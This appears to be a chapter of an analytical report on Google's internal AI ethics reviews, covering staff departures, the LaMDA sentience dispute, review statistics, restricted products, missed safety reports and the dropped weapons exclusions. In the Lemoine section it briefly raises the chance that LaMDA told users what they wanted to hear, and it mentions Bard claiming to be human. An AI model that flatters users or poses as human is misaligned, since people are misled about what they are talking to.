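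Dean conceded that Google should have handled Gebru's case "with more sensitivity", and Sundar Pichai told employees that the company would grade executives on whether they met diversity goals. Google also promised to make paper reviews more predictable. Fudzilla's *Google to change AI ethics procedures* summarised a leaked recording, obtained by Reuters, of a staff meeting where Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, described a questionnaire that would assess projects for risk and help scientists through the process. Google planned to introduce it by the end of June, and Johnson expected most papers to need no extra vetting.

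A questionnaire at the start of a project would have helped with Gebru's complaint that the objections came after months of silence. To help with her other complaints, Google would also have had to let authors see who had objected and respond to them. The new reporting line was also a limited fix, because Croak replaced Kacholia but reported to Dean, who had made the decision about the paper with Kacholia.

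Samy Bengio, who had managed Gebru and Mitchell and whom the team regarded as an ally, resigned on 6 April, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. A spokesman told the outlet that Google had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and was expanding the work. Croak promised to double the size of the ethics team. Two years later, one former employee told Bloomberg that managers had discouraged work on fairness in machine learning because it got in the way of "real work", and that doing this work had counted against the employee in a performance review. This is a single anonymous account, but hiring more researchers would not solve the problem it describes.

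Hanna and the engineer Dylan Baker left the team in February 2022, a year after the reorganisation. Hanna described higher-level managers yelling at colleagues who pointed out that a product was harming a marginalised group. Baker wrote that Google's leaders saw no reason to let employees influence the company's direction if this got in the way of growth. Both praised the Ethical AI team and criticised the people above it.

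### El Mhamdi's paper

After the reforms, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a university professor who worked part-time at Google, made a new complaint about paper reviews. In his paper, he used mathematical theorems to argue that the largest AI models are more vulnerable to attack and pose unusual privacy risks. According to Bloomberg, the paper showed that a model could not be large, robust and protective of privacy at once.

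The New York Times and Bloomberg differ on how Google responded to the paper. The Times, in an article reprinted by Communications Today, reported that Google refused in January 2022 to let the researcher publish. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, but he declined to make them and released the paper through École Polytechnique, a French university. Bloomberg dated the paper to late 2022 and reported that Google had questioned his use of its name on the research. He told Bloomberg that he volunteered to drop the affiliation to avoid the process of defending his work.

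The reports may describe different stages of one dispute, but the difference affects the charge of "research censorship" that El Mhamdi made when he resigned in early 2023. A refusal is closer to censorship than a review that the author chose to abandon. In both versions he published under another institution's name, much as Google had allowed for the Stochastic Parrots paper. This is a milder form of control than suppression, but readers don't learn that someone inside Google holds the critical view, and the option is of little use to a researcher who has no second employer. El Mhamdi said that staying at Google meant having to "serve the system and not contradict it."

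An executive presentation later warned of similar privacy violations, according to the Times. Neither outlet identified the reviewers as members of Gennai's team.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Gennai was involved in the case of Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began testing the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory language and hate speech. He came to believe that it was sentient, and in April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this. Gennai and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, looked into the claim and dismissed it, according to the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 11 June 2022).

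By then Lemoine had invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and talked to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about Google's conduct. Kantrowitz (2022) reported in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* that Google put Lemoine on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and fired him on 22 July.

Gennai and Agüera y Arcas were probably right to reject the claim. Lemoine relied on conversations in which LaMDA produced statements about its feelings and rights, but a system trained on trillions of words of human writing can produce such statements whether or not it feels anything. When Tiku asked the chatbot whether it thought of itself as a person, its answer was no. Lemoine replied that it was telling her what she wanted to hear. If so, it could have been doing the same with him. Mitchell, who used to introduce Lemoine to new employees as "Google's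 conscience", read a short version of his document and saw a computer program, not a person.

His complaint about procedure is stronger. In a June 2022 post, quoted by AI and Faith, he wrote that his boss did not believe computer programs could be people, and that this was "not something she's ever going to change her mind on". He called this faith, not science. SCIFI.radio, a fan site that closely paraphrased his account, identified the woman as Gennai and said he had asked her what evidence could convince her. The site also called her his supervisor, which is doubtful because they worked in different parts of Google.

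This is one side of a private conversation, told by a man in a dispute with his employer. If Gennai did say it, many people share her position, but a reviewer should be able to say what evidence would count against it. Her fellow reviewer, Agüera y Arcas, was clearly not closed to the idea, as he had just written in The Economist that he "felt the ground shift" under his feet while talking to LaMDA.

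Gebru thought Google and its rivals had encouraged Lemoine's mistake. Interviewed for *No, Google's AI is not sentient* (Metz, 2022), she blamed companies that kept suggesting conscious or all-knowing machines were close, and asked how anybody could be surprised when one person took it "to the extreme". She and Mitchell had warned about this kind of illusion in the Stochastic Parrots paper. Google's own researchers also warned, in their January 2022 LaMDA paper, that people might share personal thoughts with a humanlike chatbot even when they knew it wasn't human.

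## What outsiders could check, and whether the reviews constrained launches

To judge whether the AI Principles reviews worked, outsiders had to rely mostly on what Google chose to publish. From 2019, the company issued a report every year describing its review bodies and a few selected cases. These reports showed what a review looked like, but not how often reviews changed what Google launched.

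### Totals without outcomes

Google had completed more than 100 reviews by December 2018. It wrote then that most cases had aligned with the Principles, that it had modified some, and that it had held off on offering the technology in "a small number". That summary is the closest Google came to publishing results. It reported "hundreds" of reviewed projects in both 2019 and 2020, hundreds of reviews in 2022, and more than 500 in 2023. It said the 2023 figure was more than double the previous year's, so the total for 2022 was probably around 250 or lower.

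Google did not disclose in any of these accounts what share of its AI projects it reviewed, or what share of reviews ended in a change or a refusal. In 2022 it wrote that reviewers approved the majority of launches if teams applied the reviewers' suggestions. But that sentence is in a passage about ProFair, a group in the central team that tested products for fairness, so it may not cover all reviews. The suggestions may also have been modest, since the consistent outcome for datasets and models was that the team published documentation.

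The total number of reviews doesn't show whether they constrained launches. Suppose two companies each report 500 reviews. The first has 600 AI projects, and its reviewers change 200 and stop 20. The second has 10,000 projects, and its reviewers change 25 and stop none. The first company reviews 83 percent of its projects and changes or stops 44 percent of those it reviews. The second reviews 5 percent and changes 5 percent of those. The number of reviews at Google doubled in 2023, but most of that year's reviews concerned generative AI going into products, which by then had to have a review, so the increase may reflect more launches rather than stricter scrutiny.

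Rates would also need careful reading, because a strict process may record few refusals if product teams learn what reviewers reject and drop those ideas early. But Google could have published the rates with that explanation, without revealing any unreleased product.

A different weakness of the case studies is that Google picked them. All six projects it presented as examples in 2019 and 2020 went ahead in some form. One was Face Match, which lets a Google smart display recognise members of a household. Google wrote that the feature is off by default and that, after setup, all matching happens on the device. A customer can check the default setting but cannot tell whether the product team would have chosen it without a review.

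The numbers Google publicized later changed. In 2025 Google highlighted more than 300 research papers on responsible AI and counted over 150 exercises by a team that attacks its products to find harmful outputs. It reported more than 350 such exercises in 2025 alone. These figures measure how much testing Google did, not how often a bad result delayed a launch.

Google promised an external advisory group in December 2018, and the following March it created the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to "consider complex challenges" and offer diverse perspectives (Google, 2019). Kelsey Piper reported for Vox on 4 April 2019 that Google had cancelled the council, little more than a week after announcing it. Employees had protested against one of its members, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. In 2020 Google started a quarterly roundtable with academics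 and leaders of community groups. Google wrote that these discussions helped shape its decision-making but did not describe the roundtable as a check on individual reviews.

### Products that Google refused, narrowed or delayed

There is decent evidence that some reviews had consequences. Six cases stand out, though most of the detail comes from Google itself.

| Product | Restriction | Who decided | Whether it lasted |
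|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose facial recognition | Google Cloud would not sell it | Cloud's reviewers proposed this and the ATRC affirmed it in 2018 | Google still cited the decision in 2021 |
| Celebrity recognition | Only vetted media companies could use it | The ATRC approved the product | Google launched it with the limits in place |
| Creditworthiness tools | Google Cloud paused custom projects | Cloud's own review committees | Still in force at the time of the 2021 report |
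| Imagen and Parti image generators | No public release, and at first no images of people | Google named no decision-maker, but cited an AI Principles review | Google relaxed the limits in 2022 and 2023 |
| Meena chatbot | No public release | Google executives | Google opened Bard to the public in 2023 |
| Bard's claims to be human | Limits on personal pronouns and human identity | Google named no decision-maker; Wired credited Gennai's team | Google adopted them during the chatbot race |

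Facial recognition is the strongest case of the reviews constraining a launch. Customers in several sectors had asked Google for it, and Amazon and Microsoft were already selling such services in 2018, so the refusal probably cost Google business. Competitive pressure eased in June 2020, when IBM left the market and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police forces. Google's refusal after that is therefore weaker evidence of its resolve than its refusal in the first two years.

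The celebrity tool came out of the same decision, in which the ATRC told Google Cloud to focus on narrow uses. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), the nonprofit that assessed the tool, warned that customers might repurpose it for surveillance. The product team adopted BSR's recommendations. Google defined "celebrity" narrowly, restricted the tool to professionally produced content, and let celebrities opt out. Customers could not add faces to the tool. Outsiders could check this case best because Google linked to BSR's executive summary in its outline of the review process. However, BSR was working for Google, and a summary leaves out much of the evidence.

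The pause on creditworthiness tools took longer. A Google Cloud committee decided in 2019 that a product built with the technology and data of the time could disadvantage people by gender or race, and it reaffirmed this in mid-2020. A second committee then considered several custom projects for individual customers. Google says the committee turned down "many of these", which implies that it let some proceed. Google Cloud later paused this kind of work altogether. This constrained paid work, but Gennai's team can take only part of the credit, because central reviewers took part in Cloud's process while Cloud's own committees made the decisions.

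Google relaxed the restriction in stages for Imagen and Parti, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Reviewers worried about deepfakes, pornography and harmful stereotypes, and Google at first blocked images of people even in internal tests. Employees were disappointed, especially because other companies' models could produce such images. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing classifier could identify the photorealistic ones reliably enough to block them. Google began to allow images of people without photorealistic faces, but did not release Imagen to the public, partly because it tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. By the end of 2023, Google had agreed to make photorealistic images of people available too, with filters and strict testing.

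The first relaxation followed an experiment that the delay gave researchers time to run, so Google was not simply giving in to competitors. But the experiment addressed deepfakes, and Google acknowledged that the risk of unfair stereotyping remained. When Google explained the 2023 decision, it weighed deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses and creators, but did not say in that passage whether it had solved the stereotyping problem.

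The limits on Bard's pronouns show that reviewers could still win changes after ChatGPT appeared. But Google could stop Bard from claiming to be human without delaying its launch, whereas the two reviewers who opposed the release were asking Google to give up the launch date.

Google's restrictions seem to have lasted longest where they concerned a business customer's specific use, such as lending or identifying faces, and to have weakened where a rival offered the same thing to the public. Six cases are too few to prove this, and nobody outside Google can say how many similar products passed review without changes.

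### The complaint that Google was too careful

Some Google engineers thought the company was too cautious. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner of The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023, in *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening*, that Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer had pushed for years to release the chatbot that began as Meena. Executives refused, at least once saying that the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company.

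This complaint is useful evidence because it comes from people who had no reason to flatter the reviewers. It suggests that Google's safety standards, or at least its executives' appeal to them, held back an important product for more than two years. The delay hurt Google considerably, because OpenAI introduced the public to chatbots and Google had to catch up.

However, it is hard to know how much of the delay was due to ethics, because executives also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that answers questions directly could draw people away from search results and the advertisements beside them, and one that makes things up could damage the reputation of Google Search. After ChatGPT came out, executives had a commercial reason to hurry. If the safety standards had determined the launch date, Google would probably have waited until a chatbot met them, but its own testers were still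 finding dangerous answers in Bard shortly before it launched.

### What researchers found about corporate ethics reviews

*Owning Ethics*, a 2019 paper by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, draws on interviews with "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics inside Silicon Valley companies. It found that these employees had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented engineers can resolve ethical questions themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that the market sets the limits of what a company can do. An ethics owner who accepts these beliefs is listened to, but finds it hard to argue that a profitable product should not exist. Google's claim that early reviews save engineers from costly repairs is an argument that accepts these beliefs.

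Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila interviewed technology workers trying to bring AI ethics into product development. Their 2023 paper, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, reports that companies' policies, practices and outcomes did not match. It identifies three obstacles: product launches took priority, ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on. Workers who raised concerns therefore took personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

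The obstacles closely match the complaints about Google, which moved Gennai's team in 2022 and split it in 2024. But neither study measured how Google's reviews affected its launches. Interviews are a poor way to measure how often a process fails, even when they reveal how it fails, and frustrated employees may be more willing than others to be interviewed.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, a 2020 paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, including Gebru and Mitchell of the Ethical AI team, makes the strongest case for internal review. It proposes an internal audit in five stages, each of which leaves a written record. Auditors set out the product's intended use and likely harms (scoping), identify who built it and how (mapping), gather the documents (artifact collection), test the system, and compare the results with the company's principles (reflection). The method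 draws on industries such as aerospace and medical devices, where inspectors examine a product before anyone relies on it.

Internal auditors can see training data, design documents and early versions, while outsiders usually get a finished product and can only find harms after people have started using it. Nobody outside Google could have asked for a block on images of people in an internal test of Imagen. The paper also acknowledges that internal auditors share an employer, and some of its interests, with the people they audit.

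Raji later argued for outside scrutiny with Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). They compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold AI developers accountable. Accountability also depends on who selects and pays the auditors, what they are allowed to see, and what happens to their findings. BSR's assessment of the celebrity tool would do poorly on most of these points, since Google chose the assessor and the product and decided what to do with the advice.

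The two approaches are compatible. An outside auditor could sample the 500 reviews rather than repeat them all, check whether product teams made the changes they had agreed to, and see whether the executives who approved a launch had read the objections. That would answer most of the questions that Google's reports leave open. The company would have to give up some confidentiality, though financial auditors examine sensitive records without publishing them.

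### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro report

Without outside audits, the public depends on companies keeping their promises to disclose. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments. The average score was only just over half of the available points. The researchers could score only public behaviour, so a company that kept a promise in private would get no credit. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that more organisations across the field have policies on responsible AI, but that the work is not keeping pace with deployment.

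Google's most prominent lapse came in late March 2025, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a safety report. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, pointed out that Google had promised the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models, covering safety evaluations, limitations and the results of adversarial tests. It made similar promises under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

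Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". It did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. Tulsee Doshi, by then head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental", a word Gennai and Google had also used about Bard.

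Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies failing to meet "even their most basic safety and transparency commitments" are releasing models too quickly. Google published a short model card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. In August, Time reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

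The pledges that Fortune quoted set no deadline, so Google can argue that it was late but did not break them. That defence is weak because people decide whether to trust a model when it becomes available, and a safety report published weeks later cannot help them do so. Calling a widely available model experimental also does not reduce the harm it can do.

Google did better with Gemini 3. Google says it published a report at launch explaining how it had tested the model for severe risks and why it judged the model safe to deploy. It also gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model, and several independent groups, including Apollo Research, did their own assessments. Outsiders can learn much more from this than from a count of reviews, although Google still chose the evaluators.

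### The end of the list of excluded applications

A review also depends on the standard that reviewers apply. On 4 February 2025, Google removed its four exclusions, including those on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks. They also argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security amid a global competition for AI leadership.

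The first reason has some merit. The old exclusion covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and a general-purpose model has no single principal purpose. But that is a reason to rewrite the exclusion rather than delete it. The second reason is weaker, because a shared framework for managing risk does not commit a company to refusing particular work. The third is probably the real one. It is a serious position that many people who want democracies to have strong armed forces would share, but it means Google now wanted the freedom to take on work it had once ruled out.

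Google kept some of the old text, still promising to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks. In the Washington Post report *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck (2025) noted that a spokesperson declined to answer specific questions about Google's policies on weapons and surveillance.

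Human rights groups objected at once. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher quoted in Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), said Google had set a "dangerous precedent". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2025), in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments*, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". Computer Weekly pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had also loosened their rules on defence work during 2024.

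The change also made Google harder to hold to account. An outsider can compare a product with a ban, but can only guess how a company weighed benefits against risks. A former employee's August 2025 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission illustrates the difference. According to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), somebody using an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google Cloud in July 2024 for help getting Gemini to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers more reliably in aerial video. Support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. The former employee alleged that this broke the AI Principles then in force, and that Google had therefore misled investors.

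Google denied a violation, saying it had answered a general question with standard help-desk information. It also said the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use. The Washington Post noted that one of Google's video services charges 15 cents a minute for tracking objects after the first 1,000 minutes. At that price, $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage. That is a small amount for an army but not obviously meaningless, although the account may have used a service with different pricing. The complaint also cited no specific evidence for its claim that the work was connected to operations in Gaza.

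The former employee called the ordinary review process "robust" but alleged a double standard over Israel. Such praise is unusual from a critic and suggests that the weakness lay outside the reviews. A help-desk request is unlikely to prompt an AI Principles review, which mostly examined products and deals before launch. Google had anticipated this problem, and in 2022 Gennai's team was piloting a framework for surveillance risks that called for continuing checks on whether customers were using a technology as intended.

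By 2026 Google was working openly with the US military. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the company had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. A Google DeepMind researcher said about a thousand people signed an open letter of protest, but Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

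The agreement states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use. The 2018 exclusions might not have ruled out the whole deal, since Gemini is not primarily a weapon, but they would have required Google's reviewers to consider whether a particular use was acceptable. Under Bullock's reading, the use only has to be legal, and the Pentagon makes that judgment.
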